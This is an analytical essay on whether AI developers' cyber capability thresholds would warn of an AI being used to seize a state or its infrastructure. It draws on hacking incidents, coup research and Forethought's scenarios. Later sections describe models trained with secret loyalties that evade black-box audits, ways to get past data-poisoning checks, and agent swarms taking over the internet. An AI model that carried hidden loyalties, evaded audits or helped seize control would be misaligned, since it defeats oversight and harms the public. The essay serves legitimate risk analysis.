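OpenAI has removed one political risk, persuasion, from its thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. A model would reach High if its content were as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. It would reach Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI described such a model as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which is closer to seizing control than anything in its cyber thresholds.

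The April 2025 revision dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI explained that the framework was for risks that met its specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not. It said it would address persuasion through its product rules, including a ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of these risks needed society-wide solutions.

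The 2023 definition already required hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severe harm to "many individuals". The 2025 definition kept the financial threshold and changed "many individuals" to thousands. OpenAI had tracked persuasion for more than a year under almost the same definition. The main difference in 2025 was the list of five criteria. OpenAI did not specify which of them persuasion failed, but severity and speed are the most likely, since manipulating an electorate takes time and need not kill anyone. The seizure of the telephone network is weak on the same two criteria.

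The comparison with persuasion is limited. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it dropped the thresholds too, but it will keep testing models for hacking whether or not it counts seizures as severe harms. A decision not to count them would therefore affect the safeguards more than the tests. OpenAI's preference for society-wide solutions also makes less sense for hacking. It supports standards that record where online content came from, which may help voters recognise a fake video but are useless against someone with administrator privileges on the telephone network.

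Not every developer excluded political risk. Google kept its manipulation threshold, although it considers the harm slower and thinks that social defences make very costly security hard to justify. OpenAI itself returned to the subject in May 2026, when it listed harmful manipulation, including campaigns to "undermine democratic processes", in the framework it wrote for legal compliance. However, it set no capability tiers for manipulation, and so no threshold, and expects to rely mainly on measures such as monitoring after release.

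OpenAI could widen its definition of severe harm when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios. It did not mention the definition when it announced its plans for the rewrite in August.

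## From breaking into systems to controlling a state or its infrastructure

A holder who wants to control a state or its infrastructure needs much more than the ability to break into computers. It helps to separate four rungs:

1. Access: an intruder can read data or run commands on a system without permission.
2. Disruption: the intruder stops or damages a service until its owners restore it.
3. Lasting control: the intruder directs the system as it chooses, and keeps doing so while the owners try to force it out.
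4. Political authority: officials, soldiers and the public obey the intruder, or someone it has put in office.

Reaching the third rung amounts to seizing infrastructure, and reaching the fourth to seizing the state. Some actors can skip rungs, and a general with loyal troops can start near the top. But a holder whose main advantage is a model that hacks well starts at the bottom, and each step up requires things that exploits do not provide.

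### From access to disruption

Hackers working for the Chinese state have broken into American telephone networks, the first step towards controlling them. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend US civilian networks, announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies. They had also compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. Security companies call the group Salt Typhoon, and the White House later counted nine American companies among its victims. The agencies described spying, but not control over who could make calls.

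Salt Typhoon did this without relying on the ability to exploit zero-days, which developers watch most closely. In August 2025, US and allied agencies reported that it and related groups were succeeding with publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had not seen them use a zero-day. Most criminals don't use zero-days either. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026) quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who points out that it is cheaper to trick someone into handing over a password.

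Deep access to a government's systems does not bring the power to govern. An unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, but the government continued to govern throughout. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work. Dragos, a company that protects industrial environments, adds in *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) that the attacker also used the models to identify and target one such environment.

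A second Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, seems to have been preparing for the second rung. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), CISA and its partners reported that the group had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself to move from office networks into operational technology and disrupt services in a crisis or a war. The disruption would be on a large scale, but the agencies describe an aim to stop American infrastructure from working rather than to run it.

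To disrupt a physical system in a chosen way, an attacker needs process knowledge, meaning an understanding of what the machines do and how they will react. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the US and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) found four zero-days in it. These helped the software spread and gain privileges, but damaging the centrifuges also required process knowledge. Wilson reports that the attackers spent years preparing and built a physical replica of the Iranian equipment to test the software on. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced the machines and continued to enrich uranium.

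Process knowledge is probably becoming easier to acquire. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Dragos' chief executive, Robert Lee (2026), says that state-backed attackers are already mapping physical control loops, in which machines adjust themselves in response to sensor readings. AI may do some of this work for them. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that agents in a laboratory found their way around unfamiliar operational technology (OT) and moved equipment within minutes.

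An attacker who wants a large effect also has to hit many places at once, before defenders can warn each other. In December 2015, attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. ICS-CERT, then the US government's team for industrial security, reported in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of one another. Cutting the power took coordination and patience more than exploits. Several people operated the breakers from outside through ordinary remote-access tools, using what the companies believed were genuine passwords.

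Models may be well suited to supplying the coordination. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work and shared what they found, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). A holder could use thousands of agents this way without recruiting or training anyone.

### From disruption to lasting control

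The Ukrainian companies restored power within several hours. The attackers had wiped computers and damaged devices that relayed remote commands, but crews went to the substations and operated the equipment by hand. Defenders usually have this advantage over a remote attacker because they own the buildings and can unplug a machine or call the police. An attacker who wants to keep access needs ways back in that the defenders miss. If the defenders abandon the network and send crews to run the equipment by hand, the attacker needs physical force to keep them out.

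Using access also tends to reveal it. On the morning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers reached the part of the KA-SAT satellite network that its operator, Viasat, used to manage customers' modems. For a short time, they could command those modems much as Viasat could. They sent commands that disabled modems belonging to several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network Cyber Attack Overview* (2022). Viasat then secured the network and shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. An attacker who wants lasting control must either hold back from such attacks or be able to get in again after each one.

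An attacker with a model that finds zero-days on demand might be able to keep getting back in, using a new route each time defenders closed one and before they had finished investigating it. This is the best reason to think that hacking ability could let an attacker reach the third rung. The historical cases do not rule it out, because none of those attackers had such a model.

Repeatedly breaking back in would work best against systems that people can't run by hand. Crews can close a power grid's breakers manually, but a modern country can't connect its phone calls or pay millions of pensions on time without computers. Telephone and payment networks are therefore more likely targets for lasting control than a power grid. Even there, the defenders could disconnect the network, leaving the attacker in control of nothing useful. Lasting control would therefore depend on the government preferring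 a compromised network to none.

Manual fallbacks are also weaker than the Ukrainian case suggests. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (cited in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* warns that too many organisations fail to monitor their industrial networks, which makes it harder to work out what happened and restore operations correctly. An attacker who locked operators out for a week could therefore do far more harm than the 2015 blackout did.

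An attacker who took over a power company's control room would still not be running the grid, because keeping the power on also depends on people who deliver fuel and repair failed transformers. To control the grid rather than stop it, the attacker would need those people to keep working. They might do so without knowing who was in charge of the control room, but once they found out, the attacker would have to persuade or coerce them.

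### From control to authority

Disruption on a national scale can leave a government's authority intact. In November 2026, a series of outages blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, grounded all US air traffic and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency. US officials blamed a rush to update software, so this was not an attempt to seize control, but the failures were as extensive as many attackers could hope for. Wilson reports that President Trump sacked the national cyber director within days, which shows that he still had authority over his officials.

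Research on coups helps explain what else seizing a state requires. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968) describes a coup as the use of a small but critical part of the state to displace the government from control of the rest. The plotters need some army units to act and most of the others to stay put, but they do not have to defeat the army. Luttwak thought a coup would be difficult where power is spread across several centres, because seizing the capital would not give the plotters control of the other centres, or where a foreign ally could intervene.

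Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on detailed research into coups in Ghana, explains why the other units stay put. Singh argues that most officers want above all to avoid a civil war and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to work out what the others will do. The plotters therefore win by making their success seem certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". The number of soldiers with them at the start matters less than whether everyone else believes that resistance is futile.

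Hacking affects such beliefs only indirectly. A holder who controls the payment system can stop a colonel's salary, but whether the colonel gives in depends largely on what other colonels are likely to do. Obedience is the safe choice if they expect the holder to last, but the threat gives them a reason to fight if they expect the government to recover the system within a week.

This also partly explains why none of the historical attacks became a seizure. The attackers were foreign and had no one to put forward whom local officials might obey. A Russian hacker inside a Ukrainian control room's systems could open a breaker but had no authority over the Ukrainian police. Most attackers were not trying to seize control anyway. Dragos describes decades of intruders probing industrial networks, mostly for espionage. The record is therefore weaker evidence about a domestic holder of these capabilities,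 who might be allied with a politician or already run a government agency.

### What command of communications would add

Both Luttwak and Singh treat broadcasting as central to a coup. Luttwak advises plotters to seize the station that people identify with the government and to silence the others. Singh argues that a broadcast is powerful because everyone who hears it knows others have heard it too. But holding the station is not enough. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 controlled state television, but its evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and their press conference made them look nervous.

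In Turkey in July 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster and made a newsreader announce that the army was in charge. President Erdoğan used a video call on a private television channel to ask people to go out into the streets, and the coup had largely failed by morning. If the plotters had controlled the telephone and data networks, they might have blocked that call. They could also have listened in on wavering commanders and stopped loyal ones from talking to each other.

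Plotters could also interfere through private messaging. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, for the Chinese messaging service WeChat. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the worm could hijack accounts, read private messages and spread to contacts without anyone clicking on anything. A plotter with such a tool could send each commander a message, apparently from a trusted colleague, saying that the others had already joined.

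But a hacked broadcast is less convincing than one from a captured station, which is evidence that soldiers got past the guards and that nobody has yet removed them. Officers who hear a hacked broadcast may suspect a foreign power or a forgery, and the more they know about what AI can fake, the more suspicious they will be. Forged messages can fail too, because two commanders in the same building can discover the deception by talking to each other.

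Controlling communications would therefore probably help plotters more by keeping their opponents from coordinating than by convincing them that the coup had won. Even this could backfire, because an officer who can't reach anyone may follow standing orders, which come from the existing government. Armed forces also keep their own radio links for emergencies.

### Forethought's case for a coup through hacking

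Forethought's report of April 2025 describes how hacking could nevertheless produce a coup, by giving the plotters armed force directly. The argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes better than the top human experts at offensive hacking.
2. A few executives or officials have exclusive access to it.
3. The state's armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons and robots, which those few people can hack and then command.
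4. Command of a fraction of the forces is enough, provided that the others do not intervene.

The report also covers routes through weapons development, AI workforces loyal to a leader, and models with secret loyalties.

The first premise is much closer to being true than when Forethought wrote that a notable increase in coup risk would require capabilities far beyond those of the time. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical. The argument also relies on how many copies of a model can run. Forethought estimates that if models are as efficient as the brain, AI companies could run millions or billions of human-level copies by 2030, and so direct more labour towards hacking than the whole world does now.

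The second premise also depends on the defenders' capabilities. If the armed forces have a comparable model, they can look for the same flaws and fix them first. Periods of near-exclusive access have occurred, as when Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities. A lead of a few months could be plenty for breaking in, but to keep control, the holder would have to stay ahead for as long as the defenders kept trying to recover their systems, unless it could finish the coup before they recovered them.

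The third premise is not true today, because people still do most of the fighting and hold most of the weapons. Hacking a drone so that it drops out of the sky is disruption, which is very different from commanding it. Plotters who took command of a robot army would still need crews to supply it with ammunition, power and repairs, and those crews would soon notice what it was doing. That obstacle will shrink if armies automate supply and maintenance. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, which would at least force plotters to compromise several systems.

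The fourth premise has some historical support. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But those battalions had officers whom other officers knew and could negotiate with. A column of hacked robots might frighten the rest of the army into staying in barracks, or might unite it as a foreign invasion would. On Singh's account, much would depend on whether a recognisable leader appeared quickly and seemed certain to win.

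As machines replace soldiers, someone seizing power needs to persuade fewer people. If autonomous systems did nearly all the fighting and policing, whoever commanded them could impose their will on a population that had not accepted their rule. Forethought's argument is therefore fairly strong for a heavily automated state, but it does not establish that superhuman hacking would be enough to take over a state that still relies on people.

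### A smaller conspiracy

In 2026, Claude Mythos prompted a more modest argument that does not require a robot army. Because Mythos can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself on a large scale, a small group with access to it could disrupt chosen targets at a critical moment, such as a disputed transfer of power, without recruiting a team of hackers. The group would still need other means to take power, but fewer people would have to be involved in the plot.

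A smaller plot is easier to keep secret. Suppose that a coup needs 10 people to command troops and run ministries, and 30 more to break into networks, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of giving the plot away. The chance that all 40 keep the secret is about 13 percent. If a model replaces the 30 hackers, that chance rises to about 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model could make a coup much more feasible without taking over any of the political work.

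The benefit depends on who was in the coalition originally. A coup by a few generals may never have needed 30 hackers, in which case Mythos would replace very few people. Mythos also can't replace the 10 people who command troops and run ministries, and other officials would look for their cooperation before deciding whom to obey.

Anthropic tried to reduce the danger by giving selected companies that maintain important software and infrastructure early access to Mythos for defensive work. Each flaw they fix leaves a plotter with one fewer to use. This helps less against a plotter inside Anthropic, who might have the next model before those companies do.

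### Amodei and his critics on taking over the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a collection of hijacked computers under common command. The prediction resembles the third rung on a worldwide scale. Amodei thought this botnet might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, the level at which OpenAI counts economic harm as severe. His scenario involves a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, pursuing aims that nobody gave it, rather than a person using a swarm to take over a government.

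Many security specialists were unconvinced. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the claim "not a credible warning". Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne rejected the wider assumption that an AI able to hack everything could therefore control everything. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that the internet's networks and technologies are so varied that a single takeover is hard to imagine, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

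These objections mostly concern the step from disruption to lasting control, and few of the critics doubt that agents could do great damage. Sabin also quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who believes that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. The least supported part of Amodei's prediction is that the swarm would be "persistent", because the essay does not explain how the swarm would survive a worldwide effort to remove it.

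Wilson contrasts Amodei with Robert Lee of Dragos, one of many professionals who think AI leaders' focus on theoretical worst cases distracts from AI-assisted crime and warfare that are already under way. Lee considers the present danger "worse than most people realise" and thinks defenders could win, but does not expect them to. The two men differ mainly over priorities. Lee worries about industrial operators who are losing ground to human attackers now, while Amodei worries about what misaligned agents might do within a year. Lee's comments leave open whether a swarm could ever hold the internet. Neither man's concern is directly about holders, though a holder would benefit from the poor defences that worry Lee.

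Some of the technical objections to Amodei are much weaker when the attacker is a holder. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that Anthropic's best models could not copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need specialised supercomputers that exist almost only in data centres. Rob T. Lee, then at the SANS Institute, told Sabin that a swarm needs models and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run. A company that supplies a commercial model can watch the activity and cut it off, which he called "a clear leash". (He is not the Robert Lee who runs Dragos, although Dragos (2026) has since hired him.)

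These are good reasons to doubt that rogue agents or ordinary criminals could take over the internet. But a developer's chief executive already has the data centre and would decide whether to cut off the swarm. Sabin also notes that, for the hacking test, OpenAI had turned off the Hugging Face agents' safety classifiers, the filters that normally block harmful activity. The agents' behaviour in that test is therefore a poor guide to what released models will do, but a better guide to what a holder could make them do, since a holder can direct a model without such filters.

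### When hacking ability is enough

How much a holder can achieve by hacking depends on what it already has. A lone engineer with a very capable model could probably gain access to many systems and disrupt some of them, but would have no troops or officials and would have to keep using the developer's computers without colleagues noticing. The developer's chief executive has the computers and a lot of money, and might gain lasting control of a telephone or payment network if the model stayed well ahead of the defenders' models. To govern, the executive would still need troops and officials to cooperate, at least until machines can do their work.

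A government client may already have all of this. A security service, for example, has armed officers, buildings and a chain of command that people are used to obeying. It may lack only the ability to read its opponents' messages or disable their communications at the right moment. A modest improvement in hacking could then be enough to make a coup succeed, although the same model would leave the engineer far from able to carry one out. The level of hacking ability needed to seize control therefore depends on what the user already has.

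The case for relying on cyber thresholds assumes that a seizure requires strong hacking ability, though not that this ability is enough on its own. The historical cases cast some doubt on that assumption. Salt Typhoon relied on known flaws, and the attackers in Ukraine appear to have used genuine passwords, so even outsiders have reached the lower rungs without the skills that the highest thresholds describe. A holder with its own passwords and allies may need those skills even less.

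## Gaining control through authorised access, without hacking

A person has authorised access to a system if they own it or if its owner lets them use or change it. Hacking is a way to get in without that permission. A software company that sends updates to its customers, an engineer who runs a telephone network and an official who approves payments can all use their existing access to do what an intruder would need exploits to do.

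People with authorised access to a system may lawfully use it only in certain ways. A finance official who may release pensions breaks the law by withholding them from towns that voted for the opposition. But the payment system will usually carry out the unlawful order too, because it checks who gave an order and not whether the order is lawful. Someone with authorised access can therefore seize control, which is unlawful by definition, without breaking into anything. If this is a realistic way to take over a state or its infrastructure, then the premise that a seizure requires strong hacking ability is false.

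### Owners and suppliers of infrastructure

CrowdStrike sells security software for Windows computers, and its customers let it send them new files automatically. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update, which CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes as a routine one for gathering data on possible new attack techniques. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for only 78 minutes, but computers that received it crashed and kept restarting. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers were affected. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was under 1 percent of Windows devices, yet hospitals and airlines suffered major disruption.

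The failure was an accident, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) states that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online ten days later. A supplier acting on purpose could instead send software that secretly carried out its commands. Writing that software might take only ordinary programming. Getting customers who install whatever the supplier sends is harder, and no test of an AI model measures that. Like an intruder, the supplier could still lose access if customers noticed the misuse and removed the software.

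The owner of a communications network can also choose who gets to use it. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces retaking territory around Kherson relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Three people familiar with the command told Reuters that Musk had instructed a senior engineer to cut coverage in the area (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, according to Brovko in *Reuters*. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) adds that surveillance drones went dark and artillery units had trouble aiming.

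SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate, and Musk has repeatedly denied giving such an order, as dev.ua reports. In a separate dispute, Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography reported that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage in Crimea that same month, and SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) relays the explanation that he feared a "mini-Pearl Harbor". Musk says that coverage near Crimea had never been on and that he refused a request to activate it. Even by his account, a private owner decided, without using an exploit, whether an army could communicate during an operation.

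Musk could not have used Starlink to give orders to Ukrainian soldiers, so his control of the network did not amount to control of the state. But a network's owner can stop a plotter's opponents from coordinating by switching off their terminals. Musk also founded xAI, which develops the Grok models, so the same person can hold a frontier model and own a communications network.

### Officials with access to the US Treasury's payments

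An official may get similar access through an appointment. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the US Treasury, handles 87.8 percent of the federal government's payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and ordered agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. The Treasury Secretary approved a plan that gave a two-person DOGE team access to the bureau's payment systems.

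Judge Jeannette Vargas describes in *Opinion and Order* (2025) how the bureau's staff tried to contain the risks, which they knew included insider threats. They gave the team's software engineer a monitored laptop and a copy of the source code that he could edit without affecting the real systems. He was supposed to have read-only access to the payment databases, but the bureau later discovered that it had mistakenly given him permission to change the database that agencies use to certify payments. He had opened it once, under supervision, and resigned the next day.

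Nineteen states sued, arguing that the access was unlawful and threatened to expose their bank details. They also asked the court to stop the team from developing ways to pause payments for reasons outside the Treasury's legal business. The government replied that the team were Treasury employees there to modernise the systems and find fraudulent or improper payments, and that the bureau had taken precautions. Vargas found defects in how the Treasury had protected confidential information, and barred the team from systems containing it until the Treasury fixed the defects. She refused to ban work on halting payments, because the harm the states had asserted was the disclosure of their data.

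The restrictions soon loosened. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*, the court allowed a new team member access in April 2025 after the Treasury had trained and vetted him, and in May it allowed others access on similar terms. The government appealed in July. In *Brief for State Appellees* (2026), the states argued that the appeal was moot because DOGE had since disbanded. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) reports that a different appeals court lifted a similar restriction on Social Security data in April 2026 because the challengers had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without it.

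Vargas treated the case as a dispute about confidential data, not an attempted takeover. It is still a good example of how much access an appointment can give. The engineer received the source code a week after he started, without having to find a vulnerability. The main obstacles were the staff who limited his permissions and a court that issued its first order the day after the states sued. A hacking test would not measure a model's ability to overcome either obstacle.

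### AI systems that obey one leader

Owners and officials still depend on other people. Engineers would have had to carry out Musk's reported order, and any of them could have refused. Forethought describes how a leader could escape this dependence with a workforce of "singularly loyal" AI systems, which put one person's orders above the law and anyone else's orders. In one scenario, a government buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. When the head of state orders a coup, some of the robots comply.

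The head of state has the authority to command those robots and would not need to hack them. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, says in episode 46 of AXRP (2025) that it might be entirely legal under current US law to program military robots to follow the commander in chief. He also thinks that a loyal 10 percent of the robots could be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

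This route requires machines that are good at the jobs they take over and reliably obey one person. Machines that replace soldiers must be able to move, recognise people and use weapons, while those that replace officials must read files, make decisions and monitor opponents. None of these abilities involves offensive hacking, so a drone's control software could follow an illegal order to surround a parliament even if it could not find a zero-day.

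A general-purpose model that could run a ministry might have crossed a cyber threshold long before the ministry installed it. If so, the test result would give no particular warning about the installation. A more relevant test would put the model in a simulated constitutional crisis, give it conflicting orders and record whose orders it followed.

Governments are adopting AI quickly, but they are not yet using it to replace the people who carry out orders. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Neither figure shows that leaders can already do without people, because an official who uses a chatbot can still refuse an order. Developers could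 train AI systems to refuse illegal orders more consistently than people do. Whether automation helps a leader seize power therefore depends heavily on what governments require of the systems they buy.

### Loyalties hidden in a model

A developer's chief executive has no authority over soldiers or officials, but could gain influence over their work by selling the government a model with a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines such a model as one that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or check it. The simplest kind resembles a backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. At the other extreme, the model looks for opportunities to advance those interests in everything it does and decides for itself how to use them.

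Forethought explains how such a loyalty could spread. A chief executive first replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey the chief executive. These systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on to their successors. Government departments and defence contractors then buy the models and authorise them to access their own systems, without knowing that the models serve the chief executive.

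Deployed models can favour a person without anyone disclosing it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 was looking up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, and looking up his opinions is much less serious than plotting on his behalf.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a secret loyalty to a particular politician into three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, using about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, and the model encouraged violence or sabotage. In the rest, which involved a different politician or lacked the condition meant to trigger the loyalty, the model refused. All three models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of new conversations designed to trigger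 it, and in at most 1 of 100 conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models, without examining their weights. They used five techniques, such as asking directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. All five failed when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and even when the auditor knew what triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest success rate on any of the three models was 17 percent. These rates are rough, because each technique had only 30 attempts per model at each level of knowledge, but an auditor who does not suspect the right person seems to have little chance of detecting the loyalty.

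Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated random samples of it for signs of trouble. Even when only about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, one of the three samples with the highest rating was a poisoned one, which would be enough to prompt an investigation.

There are ways around this check. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first. The training data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so a filter looking for suspicious examples might have found none. A more basic weakness is that the check depends on an honest person being in charge of it. It may well catch an engineer who tampers with the data,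 but a chief executive can decide who inspects the data and what happens to their findings.

Audits can uncover hidden objectives. *AuditBench* (2026) mentions an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found one that researchers had trained into a model. Lamerton and Roger's models were also small, and their loyalty was narrow and crude. A model that worked for years inside a defence ministry on someone else's behalf would need to plan, understand its situation and avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

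AI research ability matters most for this route. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a January 2026 note from Forethought, argues that secret loyalties become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. Cyber tests do not measure this ability. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a much closer proxy for it.

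### Whether these routes still need hacking at some step

A defender of the necessity premise could accept all of this but reply that authorised access rarely extends far enough. The owner of a satellite network does not control the telephone exchanges, and a leader with loyal robots may face an intelligence agency with its own AI. On this view, someone relying on authorised access will eventually reach a system they have no permission to use, and will have to hack it.

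Forethought's scenarios give the reply some support. Of its four ways to stage a coup with military AI, only one consists of hacking the military's systems, but hacking can help with others. A chief executive with far better cyber and research capabilities than anyone else could hide an AI system's loyalties from outside auditors. In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters with access to the best hacking tools break into it and make it tell every officer that the coup already has the army's support.

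Hacking is often only one of several ways past an obstacle, however:

| Obstacle | What hacking could do | What could work without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside the developer | Alter logs and test results | An executive restricts what the auditors see |
| A rival agency with its own AI | Disable or corrupt the agency's systems | A head of state replaces its director or cuts off its funds |
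| Permission to read but not to change | Gain the missing permission | A superior grants it, or an administrator makes a mistake |
| Systems from other suppliers | Break into each of them | The holder wins the contracts or buys the suppliers |

The alternatives in the last column mostly require rank or money, and some holders have far more of these than others. A lone engineer has little of either. To get a secret loyalty past colleagues and then use it against a government, the engineer would probably have to defeat several layers of security, so the necessity premise is close to true in this case.

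A chief executive is much better placed inside the company than outside it, where they lack the authority of their position. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. If a government buys from several suppliers and tests their models independently, the executive would have to either hack or wait for years of sales. If it depends on one supplier and lets that supplier vet its own models, the executive may not need to hack at all.

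The premise is weakest for a head of state. A leader who already appoints the generals and controls the budget can remove many obstacles by giving orders, as long as enough people or machines obey. The leader might still want to read a rival's messages, but a security service may be able to do that through its existing access to telephone companies.

Even when a seizure requires hacking, the hacking may not need to be sophisticated. An executive with an administrator's password can alter a log without finding a zero-day, and an official who needs one more permission may get it by deceiving a colleague. Relying on OpenAI's Critical threshold is justified only if a seizure requires hacking at about that level, which is probably false for people with extensive access.

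Cyber thresholds could still give some warning if models' cyber abilities rise along with their other abilities. This argument holds reasonably well for secret loyalties, since the models that build them would need to be very capable. It does not hold for the simple control software in a drone, or for an owner who only needs an employee willing to switch off a network.

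## What cyber tests measure and whether they would flag the capability in time

Even where a seizure requires strong hacking ability, a cyber threshold provides warning only once someone tests the model and concludes that it has crossed the threshold. The detection premise is that this will happen before the model is good enough to help its holder take over a state or its infrastructure. Developers test narrower skills, such as finding flaws in browsers, rather than testing for takeovers directly.

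### How developers reach a decision

No single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. Developers often test before and after adding safeguards, and again shortly before release. The results without safeguards are the most relevant to a holder.

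In a capture-the-flag task, the model attacks a small, isolated program or computer and proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. An exploit benchmark measures how many of a set of known vulnerabilities the model can turn into working exploits. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must move from machine to machine until it reaches a goal. Developers also ask experts to probe the model or to watch it attack real software. Some run controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools.

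| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Single skills, such as breaking into one machine | A realistic network, and the need to work out what to attack |
| Exploit benchmark | Turning vulnerabilities into exploits | Most of what an attacker does after getting in |
| Cyber range | Linking many steps across a network | Usually live defenders and real users |
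| Expert-led trial | Finding zero-days in widely used products | All but a few targets |
| Controlled trial | How much the model helps a person | What the model can do alone |

As developers have described them, these tests rarely involve industrial equipment, attacks on many targets at once, or keeping control for weeks while the owners try to take it back.

Test scores overstate the capability of a model that saw the solutions during training and understate that of a model with poor tools. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated and cannot measure further progress.

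The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, started with public capture-the-flag tasks and then built its own cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the public tasks lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

### How OpenAI assessed Astra

The fullest public example of a threshold decision is OpenAI's assessment of Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

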